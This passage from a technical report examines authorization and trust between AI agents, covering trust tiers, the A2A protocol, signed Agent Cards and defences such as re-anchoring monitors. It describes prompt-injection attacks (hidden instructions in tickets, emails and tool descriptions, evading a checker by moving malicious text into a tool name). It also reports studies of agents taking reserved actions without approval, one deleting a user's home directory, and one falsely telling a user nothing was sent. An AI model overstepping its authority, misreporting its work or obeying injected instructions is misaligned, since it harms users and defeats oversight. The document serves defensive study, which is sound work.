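An action can also change columns. Finance can cancel a scheduled payment only until the bank sends it, so the payment agent has to complete the stricter check before then. Actions that look safe one at a time may be unsafe together, as when one agent retrieves bank details, another fills in a form and a third submits it, so the team should classify the result of the whole sequence. Creating a sub-agent or giving another agent credentials belongs in the column of the most serious action that agent could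 then take.

With only three columns, an email asking when the housings will arrive shares a column with a payment because both have external effects, though the email is far less consequential. A team that sends many routine messages would benefit from a separate column for external communication, as in *Proactive Service Agents*.

Some frameworks use a score instead of a table. *Recursive Governance* multiplies an agent's impact (up to 10) by its autonomy (up to 5), takes 60 percent of the result and adds 40 percent of a tool score capped at 20. A score ranks a long list of agents quickly, but a low value on one factor can offset a high value on another. An agent with the maximum impact and the maximum tool score but an autonomy of 1 gets 6 + 8 = 14 points, which is below the 15.2 needed for the second-highest risk level. A closely supervised agent with access to export-controlled drawings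 could get this score. In a table, the tier 4 check applies regardless of the agent's autonomy.

### How published schemes compare

None of the published schemes has become a standard. In February 2026, NIST was still asking the public how AI agents differ from other software and which identity standards exist for them (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

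AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends dividing agents into three zones: public, internal operational and privileged. The team documents which paths between zones it allows, separates the zones on the network and has each agent accept instructions only from a list of authorised coordinators. A separate policy at the tools blocks forbidden calls, even from agents that can reach those tools. Automated checks raise an alarm if a configuration change opens an unauthorised path. AWS lists "Treating all internal agents as implicitly trusted" among common mistakes, because one compromised agent could then command all the others. It adds that separating networks doesn't verify who is calling.

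The warning is sound, and the experiments with laundered instructions support it. The zones sort agents by how much damage they could do, so they overlap more with the consequence columns above than with the tiers. The payment agent and the drawings agent would probably both be privileged, although the payment agent mainly needs protection against false requests and the drawings agent against leaks. The supplier's sales agent doesn't clearly fit in any zone, since the manufacturer can't put another company's agent in a zone of its own network.

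FINOS, the foundation behind the isolation guidance, describes the danger in *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, a risk catalogue entry that gives no levels. It lists poisoned messages, corrupted shared data, impersonation, inherited privileges and chains of failures as five ways for a compromise to spread. An attack may move between agents with similar powers, or from a minor agent to a powerful one. In one hypothetical case, a compromised fraud-detection agent gives false clearances to a payment agent, which then lets fraudulent transactions through.

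That case is a good argument for assigning tiers to connections. A team that assigned tiers only to agents might check the payment agent closely but neglect the minor agents whose messages it trusts. The matching FINOS control calls for a matrix of which agent types may communicate, along with a classification by data sensitivity, privilege and risk. Each institution decides how many classes to use and where to set the boundaries between them.

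*WebMCP-Phalanx* comes closest to combining source and consequence. It protects agents that use WebMCP, a draft web standard under which a page can offer tools to a visiting agent. The browser labels each tool:

- **Green:** the tool has a verified origin and behaves as declared. The agent may use it directly.
- **Yellow:** the origin is verified, but the tool changes something on the page or in its surroundings. A light check of its content comes first.
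- **Red:** the tool has no legitimate origin, or the browser has caught it doing something undeclared. The system isolates or blocks it, and only at this level may it ask the user for consent.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who compromises any script on a page can pass this scheme's origin check. Browsers treat every script on a page as having the page's origin, including advertising and analytics code from other companies, so any script that registers a tool gets a valid credential. In the researchers' test of malicious tool descriptions, 71 of 80 attacks succeeded with labels alone, compared with 69 of 80 with no defence. None succeeded when a second model, which had no power to use tools, read the descriptions first. But an attacker who knew the second model's instructions got 15 of 16 descriptions past it by moving the malicious part into the tool's name.

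Any scheme based on source has the same gap, including the four tiers. A compromised planning agent has genuine tier 1 credentials, just as a compromised advertising script has the genuine origin of the supplier's website. The consequence columns limit the damage because they require further checks on a payment even when the sender's identity is genuine.

### Is ownership a good guide to risk?

Reid and colleagues call the kind of boundary a connection crosses "the central variable for governance". They distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. A company can inspect, correct or switch off its own agents. With a partner's agent, the company relies on a contract or a shared platform's terms, and with an unknown agent on the internet, it may have no remedy.

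In Li and Xia's example, a company's agent renews a cloud service. The provider sees a properly authenticated request but not the employee's original instruction or the limits on the agent. If the two sides later disagree, the company can offer a log as evidence, but it also controls that log. Better authentication doesn't solve this. The open problems between organisations listed in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) include whose evidence should count after a harmful chain of actions and who may vouch for an agent that the receiver has never met.

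In their zero-trust guidance, by contrast, Rose and colleagues tell organisations to assume that an attacker is already on their network, so owning an agent is no reason to accept its request. The laundering attacks support this, because the harmful order came from the system's own orchestrator.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Reid and colleagues also want authorisation checked at every privileged action, even within a single organisation. Rose and colleagues accept that a company may treat devices it doesn't manage differently, and even refuse all their connections, and that it can't impose its internal policies on outsiders. In their model, ownership can raise or lower confidence in a request but can't replace the authorisation check.

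Zero trust is right about the decision to allow an action, because a company can know who built the planning agent without knowing what that agent has recently read. Ownership determines more of what the company can demand beforehand and do afterwards, including whether it can read the agent's instructions, see its logs, repair it or recover the money. None of these works measures whether outside agents are also compromised more often than the company's own.

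*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) shows how a system can use both ideas. An agent signs its request and attaches a certificate from its organisation. The receiving organisation checks that the sender's organisation is a federation member in good standing, then applies its own policy in code to every tool call, so neither side has to trust the other's model. The prototype falls short of this because it verifies the requesting agent's certificate only where the request enters the federation. A real deployment would send the certificate with every handover.

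The supplier's request for payment to a new bank account shows why the manufacturer needs both a tier and a check of identity and permission. The sales agent may have valid credentials and permission to submit changes to the supplier's details, so that check alone could let the request through. The tier also reflects that the manufacturer can't inspect the sales agent or count on getting the money back, which justifies a phone call to a number already on file.

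## Checks between agents in the same organisation

Confirming a request by phone protects the manufacturer against false requests from outside, but its own agents can exceed their permissions even when nobody is attacking them. For example, the head of purchasing asks only for a draft order, one agent hands the job to another, and an agent two steps later sends the order to the supplier.

### Overstepping without an attacker

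In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They assembled 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and legal work. In each task, the user asks for some preparatory work and reserves at least three actions for their own approval. In one finance task, the agents must compare pending vendor payments with purchase orders and delivery records, then draft a payment batch, but must not issue the payments until the user approves. The tools for the reserved actions are available throughout, and no task contains an attack or a malicious agent.

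Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with a single agent, with networks of peers that can hand work to one another, and with trees in which supervisors divide the work among the agents below them. The table shows averages for five teams that each used one model throughout.

| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks with all required work done | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
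| Two peers | 2 | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Four peers | 4 | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| Eight peers | 8 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One level of supervisors | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Two further arrangements, a four-peer network and a two-level tree, gave the agents specialist roles, bringing the number of arrangements to nine. Across all the trees, teams completed 97.1 percent of tasks and took an unauthorised action in 11.7 percent. Across all the peer networks, they completed 86.1 percent and took an unauthorised action in 0.7 percent. Although the specialist tree included a compliance worker, the team took an unauthorised action in 12.6 percent of tasks, slightly more often than in the ordinary two-level tree.

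Xu and colleagues count 90,000 runs, including those with the two defences described below. However, their token totals and percentages for the team that used only GPT-5.6 Sol fit 200 tasks per arrangement instead of 600, which would make the total about 80,000. The smaller number of tasks would make that team's figures less precise, but it hardly changes the comparison between arrangements.

The number of agents doesn't explain the difference, since eight peers did no worse than two. Deep trees make many more tool calls, which gives them more chances to make an unauthorised one. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the three-level tree made about 90 calls per task, compared with 7 for the single agent. But the share of calls that were unauthorised also rose, from roughly 0.1 to 1.2 percent.

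Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to restatement. A peer that receives the user's request can act on it directly, while a worker in a tree sees only what its supervisor passes on. In one run, a user asked for a child's immunisation record to be prepared for a school and reviewed by a nurse before anything was sent. The top supervisor passed on the review condition correctly, but a supervisor below it passed on an empty message. Two workers then reconstructed the task without the condition and sent the record. The top supervisor told the user that nothing had gone to the school.

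This explanation fits some models better than others. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in the three-level tree, an unauthorised action occurred in 23 percent of tasks, but the model that judged the transcripts found a lost or weakened restriction in only 1 percent. If the judge was right, most of the agents that overstepped had received the restriction and acted anyway. The prompts may have contributed, because Xu and colleagues told workers to complete their assignment "end-to-end" and use all relevant tools, but didn't tell peers to do the same. This difference could account for both the extra completed work and some of the extra violations, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from hierarchy alone.

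The supervisors' instructions required every assignment to include a section on the user's authorisation boundary, but the trees still overstepped it, which shows that a reminder isn't enough.

### Strong leads and cheap workers

The sixth team combined a GPT-5.6 Sol lead with workers running the cheaper, weaker GPT-5.4 Nano. Across the eight multi-agent arrangements, it took unauthorised actions in 12.5 percent of tasks, more than either the all-Nano team (5.2 percent) or the all-Sol team (0.6 percent).

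When Sol restated the task, it often dropped or weakened the user's restriction. The judge found this in about 45 percent of the all-Sol team's runs and 47 percent of the mixed team's, usually at the first handoff. Sol workers still rarely took the reserved action, but Nano workers often did. Testing Sol alone would miss this problem, since the single Sol agent overstepped in only 1 percent of tasks. Wang and Mannby found a similar weakness when a cheap sub-agent read documents for a strong orchestrator, but in their case the attacker had planted forgeries.

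A single agent can also overstep its authority. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with an acceptable route and a shortcut that broke a rule. For example, an agent asked only to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for useful details. The most capable models overstepped in 43 to 61 percent of runs, although in 86 percent of the tasks analysed, at least one model finished without overstepping.

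These results probably differ because of the tasks. In *MASDRIFT* the user says which actions are off limits, while many limits in Cao and colleagues' tests come from professional norms or company policy. Cao and colleagues also kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs overstepped, or sent it to a person for review, so their figures reflect a stress test rather than ordinary use. Most of the violations involved reading data that the task didn't need.

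### Re-anchoring and narrowing policies

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. In both, a separate authorisation agent first reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes one rule for each tool. Each rule sets what an agent may do with the tool and whether it may do so now, only after a later approval, or never. In the finance task, the agents may draft the payment batch now but may issue payments only after the user approves.

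The first defence is re-anchoring, which means checking a pending action against the original user's request instead of what the last agent said. It works like this:

1. The system stores the rules outside the team of agents, so no handoff can alter them.
2. When an agent tries to use a tool, a monitor holds the call.
3. A second model compares the details of the call, such as the recipient, with the rule for that tool. A match scores 0, an unclear case 1 and a mismatch 2.
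4. The timing in the rule also gets a score: 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never".
5. The higher score decides. The monitor allows the call at 0, asks the user at 1 and refuses at 2.

A payment from the drafted batch scores 0 for its details and 1 for its timing, so the monitor asks the user. A payment to a vendor outside the batch scores 2, so the monitor blocks it, even if a supervisor ordered it.

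The second defence sends the rules down the delegation chain with the task. It relies on attenuation, the principle that each handover may keep or narrow the permissions received but never widen them:

1. The first agent receives the same rules as in re-anchoring.
2. At each handoff, a model adapts the rules for the next agent. It sees the current rules, the sub-task, the next agent's role and the list of tools, but not the user's request.
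3. Ordinary code discards any change that would widen a permission.
4. The monitor checks each call against the version of the rules that reached the calling agent.

The next table compares the results over the eight multi-agent arrangements. The last two columns show the change in completed tasks, in percentage points.

| Team | Unauthorised actions, no defence | With re-anchoring | With narrowing | Completion, re-anchoring | Completion, narrowing |
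|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | +0.7 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| Sol lead, Nano workers | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Re-anchoring lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. The narrowing policy led to fewer violations, but with Qwen3.7 Plus it blocked 54.5 percent of the attempted calls that the tasks required. Re-anchoring never blocked more than 3.5 percent of such calls.

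The narrowing policy does so badly because the model that adapts the rules has to predict what later agents will need without access to the user's request. If it bars a tool by mistake, no later agent can get the tool back, because the code only lets the rules become stricter. Suppose the head of purchasing asks for a draft order, and the planning agent delegates a stock check first. The model bars the tool for drafting orders because a stock check doesn't need it, so the next agent can't draft the order.

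This result covers one way of narrowing permissions. Xu and colleagues did not test a chain in which people decide beforehand what each agent needs and code enforces those limits. A fixed limit, such as EUR 50,000, can be passed down a chain without guessing. It seems sensible to use such limits to cap what each agent can do, and re-anchoring to decide whether the user asked for a particular action.

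Violations remain under re-anchoring largely because the experiment had no live user, so the software approved every question that the monitor would have put to one. When Xu and colleagues rescored the same runs as if the user had refused every time, unauthorised actions fell to 0.1 percent of tasks or less. Completion fell by a further 5.8 points for the all-Sol team and at most 1.1 points for the others. The monitor therefore caught nearly all the reserved actions while asking about only 1.1 to 2.7 percent of calls, but its protection depends on how the person answers.

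Re-anchoring also has limits that the experiment did not test. If an attacker changes the order from 200 housings to 300 and the head of purchasing never stated a quantity, the call may still match the request. One model writes the rules and another judges the details, and either can make a mistake. For payments, a tool gate with fixed limits should back up the monitor.

### The minimum for agents on the same team

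These results suggest minimum requirements for tier 1, starting with a separate identity for each agent. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a common weakness in which agents log in with fixed credentials that carry no information about the user, and tools sometimes share one token with broad access. A downstream tool then accepts a call only because it came through the orchestrator.

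Red Hat proposes a new token for every handover. The orchestrator sends the user's token to an identity provider, the service that issues credentials, and receives a short-lived token for the next agent or tool. The new token names the user and the agent acting for them, and covers only the permissions needed for that step. Red Hat sells software for running such systems and reports no test of the design against attacks, but the exchange follows an existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, also gives each agent its own identity and an activity log.

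Separate identities would have shown which two workers sent the immunisation record, but would not have stopped them. This is because a token proves who is acting and for whom, but not that the user wanted this action.

Each agent should also have only the tools it needs. Xu and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the incident to an agent with full access to the file system. Access to only the project directory would have limited the damage, regardless of what the sub-agent misunderstood.

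Limiting each agent's access also protects against attackers. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) took 649 malicious emails that had fooled a single email assistant running GPT-5 mini. They split the assistant into a reader that couldn't send email and an actor that could, but saw only the reader's summary.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One agent | 649 of 649 |
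| One agent that first writes a structured summary | 92 of 649 |
| Separate reader and actor | 2 of 649 |
| Separate reader and actor, with a structured summary | 0 of 649 |

The attacks were not designed to get past this defence, and Cheng and Tsao did not measure whether the assistant could still handle legitimate requests to send email. Even so, removing a tool from the agent that reads outside text clearly did more to stop these attacks than tidying up the text.

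The structured summaries show why messages between agents should be typed, meaning that they have fixed fields. The summaries had separate fields for the sender, subject and content, but the content field accepted free text, and malicious content got into 63.7 percent of the summaries the reader produced. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) bases its defence on data types because a stricter design suits only simple applications. In that design, the agent that reads untrusted text can return only references to it.

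Typed messages may also suit how models already work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they treat one another as long-lived peers.

Finally, consequential actions need re-anchoring. Xu and colleagues applied it to every tool call, which increased token use by 6.6 to 19.3 percent. Applying it only to actions with irreversible or external effects should use fewer tokens, though they did not test this. It would also miss most of the violations that Cao and colleagues found, since those involved reading too much data. The limits on each agent's data access have to cover those violations.

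Checks of this kind can work in a very large team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 Anthropic agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own isolated machine without internet access and its own branch of the code, and could share work only through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. A proof is unusually easy to check because software can verify every step, whereas no program can verify a claim that the factory needs 200 housings in the same way.

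### What another team's agent adds

In tier 2, the receiving team has its own rules and responsibilities. Re-anchoring the purchasing agent's request shows that the head of purchasing wanted a payment, but not that finance allows it. The payment agent therefore also needs to apply finance's policy, such as a rule that nobody may approve both an order and its payment. If the two teams' policies conflict, the stricter one should apply, as in the scoring by Xu and colleagues.

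Each agent also needs a named human owner who can explain what it is supposed to do and switch it off. Otherwise, the finance department may notice strange requests from the purchasing agent and have nobody to call.

The payment agent should accept requests only from callers on a permitted list, as AWS recommends for its zones. The list should also state which actions each caller can request, because a reporting agent that is allowed to request payment totals doesn't need to start payments.

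Both teams should be able to read a log that records who made each request, whose authority it relied on, which rule applied and what the tool did. The tools themselves should write the entries. In the immunisation case, the agents' final report was false, but the record of tool calls showed both transmissions.

### When a platform makes every agent a teammate

A platform's default settings can remove the boundary between teams before anyone has thought about it. The security company AppOmni found this in Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's widely used workplace software. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November 2025, the same month AppOmni (2025) announced a product for detecting attacks that exploit such settings.

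Three defaults together let the system find another agent to finish a job. The available language models supported this feature, called agent discovery. Agents that a company deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and teammates could discover each published agent.

AppOmni's researcher tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One sorted support tickets, and the other could read and change records. A user with few privileges created a ticket that contained hidden instructions. When an administrator asked the sorting agent to process the ticket, the system brought in the record agent, which copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. In other tests, the researcher got the agents to give an attacker administrator rights and to email data out of the company.

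ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the attack. The attack worked because the agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the job, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. This is another confused deputy problem, in which the default grouping gave the misled agent access to a more powerful one.

The researcher demonstrated this on a system they had set up, not on a customer's. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. AppOmni recommends separate teams for separate tasks and human supervision of any tool that can change records or send email. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes a supervised mode and a way to limit the roles an agent inherits from the user. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance*, updated in September 2026, also covers permissions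 for individual agents.

A list of permitted callers for the record agent would have stopped this version of the attack if it had excluded the sorting agent. A token that covered only that one ticket would also have stopped it. A company that uses such a platform should compare the platform's automatic groups with its own register of connections, because the software may put two agents on the same team even though different departments are responsible for them.

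### What "order approved" means

Suppose the planning agent sends the purchasing agent the message "order approved" over a verified connection. Both agents are on the same team, but the message doesn't show who approved what. The factory manager may have approved the production schedule, which calls for 200 housings, while nobody has approved spending EUR 40,000. Or the head of purchasing may have approved a draft that has since changed.

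The purchasing agent should treat the message as a report that an approval exists. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, similarly treats sub-agents' output as information, including any instructions it contains. That is a sensible aim for a model's training, but the purchasing system shouldn't depend on the model behaving this way.

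The planning agent should instead send an approval number in a fixed field. The purchasing system uses the number to find the original record, which the planning agent can't edit, and checks these points before it sends the order:

| Question | Where the answer comes from | What the order needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it? | The approval record | The head of purchasing |
| Could that person approve it? | The company's spending rules | Authority for at least EUR 40,000 |
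| What did they approve? | The saved version of the order | The same supplier, part, quantity and price |
| Which action does it cover? | The approval record | Sending the order, not only drafting it |
| Is it still valid? | The record's date and status | Not expired, withdrawn or already used |

Ordinary code can make all five comparisons if the records use fixed fields. If the approval covers only the production schedule, the purchasing agent can draft the order but can't place it unless the head of purchasing has already given the agent a standing permission that covers it, such as the earlier one for up to EUR 50,000 with approved suppliers. If the record is missing or unclear, the system should ask the head of purchasing rather than the planning agent, which can only repeat its claim.

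When the invoice arrives, the purchasing agent asks the payment agent to pay it. A message saying only "order approved" is again not enough. The payment agent confirms that the purchasing agent is on finance's list of agents allowed to request payments. It then compares the invoice with the order and the warehouse's delivery record, and checks the bank account against the supplier file that finance maintains. If the warehouse has recorded only 180 housings, the payment agent holds the payment, even though the head of purchasing approved the order for 200.

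## Checks on agents run by another organisation

The payment agent notices the 20 missing housings because the manufacturer keeps the order, the delivery record and the supplier file itself. The manufacturer has much less information for checking a message from the supplier's sales agent, because it doesn't even know which other agents helped write the message.

On a tier 3 connection, the receiving side has to answer four questions, and the evidence for one says little about the others.

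| Question | Evidence that helps | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this request? | A login or signature that uses a known key | Whether an attacker controls the sender |
| Whose authority does it carry? | A grant signed by the principal | Whether the principal understood the grant |
| Does that authority cover this action? | A comparison, in code, of the request with the grant | Whether the action is a good idea |
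| Is the returned work sound? | Records that the sender can't edit | Mistakes in those records |

The A2A protocol handles the sender's identity fairly well. It leaves most of the rest to the companies that use it.

### An A2A exchange from discovery to completion

The first stable version of A2A, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted the project since August. It is unclear how widely companies use it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations, while *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Supporting a standard takes little effort, so the supplier may well still send emails, and the same four questions apply to them.

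The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the exchange. If the purchasing agent wants a quotation from the sales agent, it goes like this:

1. The purchasing agent fetches the sales agent's Agent Card from a standard address on the supplier's website. It can also get the card from a catalogue or from its own configuration.
2. The card lists the login methods that the sales agent accepts. The purchasing agent obtains a credential outside A2A and attaches it to every request. The supplier's server must check the credential each time, then apply the supplier's own rules on what this caller may do.
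3. The purchasing agent sends a message asking for the price of 200 housings. The sales agent can answer directly or open a task. A task has its own number and belongs to a context, an identifier that groups related tasks and messages into one conversation.
4. The sales agent works on the task. Meanwhile, the purchasing agent can ask for updates, keep a connection open to receive them, or register a web address where the sales agent delivers them.
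5. The sales agent may pause the task because it needs more information or an authorisation, such as a credential or a person's approval.
6. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it is completed, the quotation arrives as an artifact.

"Completed" means only that the sales agent has reported the task as finished. The purchasing agent never sees which model, tools or other agents the sales agent used in step 4, so it has to judge the quotation without that information. The designers made it this way so that companies with different software can work together without revealing how their agents work.

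### What a signed Agent Card proves

The purchasing agent relies on the card to learn where to send its requests and how to log in. *Card signing*, from the documentation of the agent software framework AG2, explains that someone who alters or replaces the card can redirect the requests to another server or remove a login requirement. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks has written about. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the agent's address. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, which the client's model then reads.

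A signature lets the purchasing agent detect changes to the card. The supplier puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order, and signs it with a private key. The purchasing agent puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the address since the supplier signed the card, the check fails. According to AG2, the signature still works after someone has stored the card or passed it through a catalogue, whereas an encrypted connection to the supplier's website protects the card only while it is being sent from there.

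The check is reliable only if the public key belongs to the supplier. A2A allows the signature to include a link to the key, so an attacker could write a card in the supplier's name, sign it with their own key and link to that key. A client that used the linked key would find the signature valid. The A2A Protocol specification lets clients keep their own store of trusted keys but doesn't require it. The manufacturer should get the supplier's key when it sets up the business relationship and reject cards signed with any other, unless the supplier confirms a new key through a known contact.

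Even with the right key, a signature covers only part of what the purchasing agent might want to know:

| Part of the card | What the signature proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The holder of the supplier's key signed this card | Whether the supplier deserves the manufacturer's trust |
| Address | Nobody has changed it since the signing | Whether an attacker has taken over the server there |
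| Login methods | The supplier listed these methods | Whether someone has stolen a credential |
| Skills | The supplier published these descriptions | Whether the agent can do what they describe |

The skills listed in an agent's description are self-reported, whether or not the description is signed. A signed description can also contain a hidden instruction, so ordinary code should read the address and login methods, and the description's text should not reach a model that has powerful tools.

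Signing is optional in A2A, and many agent cards have more basic problems. While building a catalogue of cards, Lane (2026) concluded that most published agent cards are not actually A2A. The purchasing agent should therefore check a card's format first.

### A2ABreak: attacks that follow the rules

The A2A protocol has gaps that signed cards and valid logins don't close. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that remain possible when everyone obeys the specification. Their attacker has a valid login, follows every requirement and recommendation, and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing.

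Researchers used language models to break version 1.0.0 of the specification into 929 statements. They built a finite-state machine from the statements that describe how an exchange moves forward. It maps the 37 states an exchange can be in and the 76 permitted moves between them. They searched this map for sequences of permitted moves that defeat one of the specification's security goals, and found 11 weaknesses.

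The tool proposed 17 different candidate weaknesses over five runs, and its automatic check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They removed a duplicate, rejected four and confirmed 11, which gives a precision of 73.3 percent (11 of 15). The researchers also report an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real weaknesses found, of 84.6 percent. That score is possible only if the tool found every real weakness, so they must have counted only weaknesses the tool had proposed, and the specification may contain others.

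The researchers judged their own findings, but also built machine-checked models of the three weaknesses described below. In each model, the attack worked against A2A's existing protections and failed once the researchers added their proposed fix. They did not attack any real product. The 11 findings are gaps in A2A's rules, and a careful supplier may already have closed some of them in its own software.

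A2A ties each task to the client that created it, but Lotfi and colleagues found no such rule for contexts. Suppose a competitor of the manufacturer also buys from the supplier and learns the identifier of the manufacturer's context. It logs in with its own valid credential and starts a new task in that context. The server checks that the task number is consistent with the context, but a new task has no number yet, so the request passes. The sales agent then answers with the manufacturer's conversation in its memory and may reveal the negotiated price. The competitor's message also stays in the history, where it can distort the manufacturer's next quotation.

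The attacker first has to obtain the identifier, and how they would do so is not explained. It is also debatable whether the A2A Protocol specification allows the attack. Lotfi and colleagues read its mandatory access checks as covering only tasks, but the same part of the specification requires an authorisation check on every request and mentions "tasks and other resources". On that broader reading, a server that gives the competitor access already breaks the rules. However, the specification lets each agent's developer decide who may see what, and it has no rule that a context belongs to whoever started it, so two careful developers could decide differently. Lotfi and colleagues propose an explicit rule that only the creator of a context, or someone the creator has authorised, may use it.

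An agent knows who called it directly, but A2A doesn't identify who started the chain of requests. Suppose the supplier's sales agent passes part of the manufacturer's request to a foundry's agent, which passes it to a testing laboratory's agent. The laboratory's agent needs the manufacturer's test records, so it pauses its task and asks for authorisation. That request goes back through the foundry's and supplier's agents to the manufacturer's purchasing agent, where it appears to come from the sales agent. If the purchasing agent sends a credential back the same way, the foundry's agent can keep a copy and use it later.

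The specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, or at least making them usable only by that agent. Lotfi and colleagues reply that nobody can follow this advice if the protocol doesn't identify the last agent in the chain. They propose a signed token that names the original requester and every agent in between, along with credentials that work only for a named recipient.

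Eon, a cloud data company, ran into this problem when it moved three agents of its internal assistant behind A2A. It reports in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol doesn't carry the identity of the person asking. Eon would choose A2A again. That seems reasonable for a company that can add the missing identity to its own agents, but the manufacturer can't add it to a foundry's agent two companies away.

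**Unverified skill claims.** A malicious agent can advertise a skill it doesn't have, such as checking export documents. A client chooses it based on its card and sends it confidential data. The agent keeps the data and returns an invented result, and no error appears because every message follows the protocol. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that an independent organisation should test skills and sign a statement about them, and that clients should take that organisation's key from their own settings rather than from the card. They acknowledge that the statement wouldn't cover the agent's later behaviour.

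The manufacturer chose its supplier before any agents were involved, so it is less exposed to false claims about an agent's skills than a company whose agents pick partners from a public catalogue. The simplest protection is to let the purchasing agent send confidential data only to partners that a person has approved.

The other eight weaknesses include streams of updates that continue after a client loses access, agents that wait for one another in a circle, and paused tasks with no time limit.

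Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity problems to the maintainers of A2A. The project's technical steering committee replied and is working with them on changes, but the researchers do not report a finished fix. Ghumare, who read the specification on 17 August 2026, describes two related rules that a copy from April lacks. An agent must not treat a pause for authorisation as permission to do anything, and it must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages. These rules limit what an approval covers, but they don't give contexts an owner, pass on the requester's identity or verify skills.

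Version numbers can mislead. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) describes how version 1.1.0 of a Java toolkit for A2A lets developers control each user's access to tasks. That number refers to the toolkit, not the A2A specification, and the feature covers tasks rather than contexts. It is better for the manufacturer to ask the supplier how its software handles each problem than which version it runs.

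### How EUR 120 became EUR 9,000

Companies can add some of the missing protection on top of A2A. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built and attacked such a system for a medical reimbursement with invented data. A client starts the request, a patient agent sets out what it authorises, a hospital agent validates the claim, and an insurance agent decides whether to pay. The researchers added three layers of checks, one at a time:

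| Set-up | What the new layer checks | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A alone | | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| With signed caller details | Who the direct caller is | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| With evidence of authorisation | The amount, beneficiary, chain of agents and expiry date | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| With a signature on each request | Whether anyone has altered or reused the request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

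The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonation, altered amounts, an unauthorised agent in the chain and the reuse of old requests. Excluding network time, the slowest 5 percent of requests took more than 13 milliseconds. A language model usually takes far longer than that to write an answer, so speed is a poor reason to skip these checks.

The successful attack added permission to approve reimbursements to the permissions the patient agent had given the hospital agent. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but not whether permissions had grown from one agent to the next. Donno and colleagues tested this component on its own. To attack the whole system this way, an outsider would have needed its secret key.

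The hospital agent did have the key, and a separate experiment tested what it could do as a legitimate member of the chain. The system protected the authorisation with an HMAC, a code computed from a message and a secret key. If someone without the key changes the message, the code no longer matches, which reveals the change. But checking the code requires the same key, so anyone who can check it can also produce a valid code for a different message.

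The hospital agent received an authorisation for at most EUR 120 and did the following:

1. It changed the maximum to EUR 9,000.
2. It computed a new hash of the authorisation. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does.
3. It added its own, legitimate entry to the chain of agents and computed a new HMAC with the shared key.
4. It put everything into a new request and signed that with its own private key.

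The insurance agent then ran its checks, and all of them passed:

| Check | Why it passed |
|---|---|
| Signature on the request | The hospital agent had really sent it |
| Caller details | The hospital agent was the expected caller |
| HMAC on the authorisation | The hospital agent had the shared key |
| Hash of the authorisation | It matched the new amount |
| Chain of agents | The right agents appeared in the right order |

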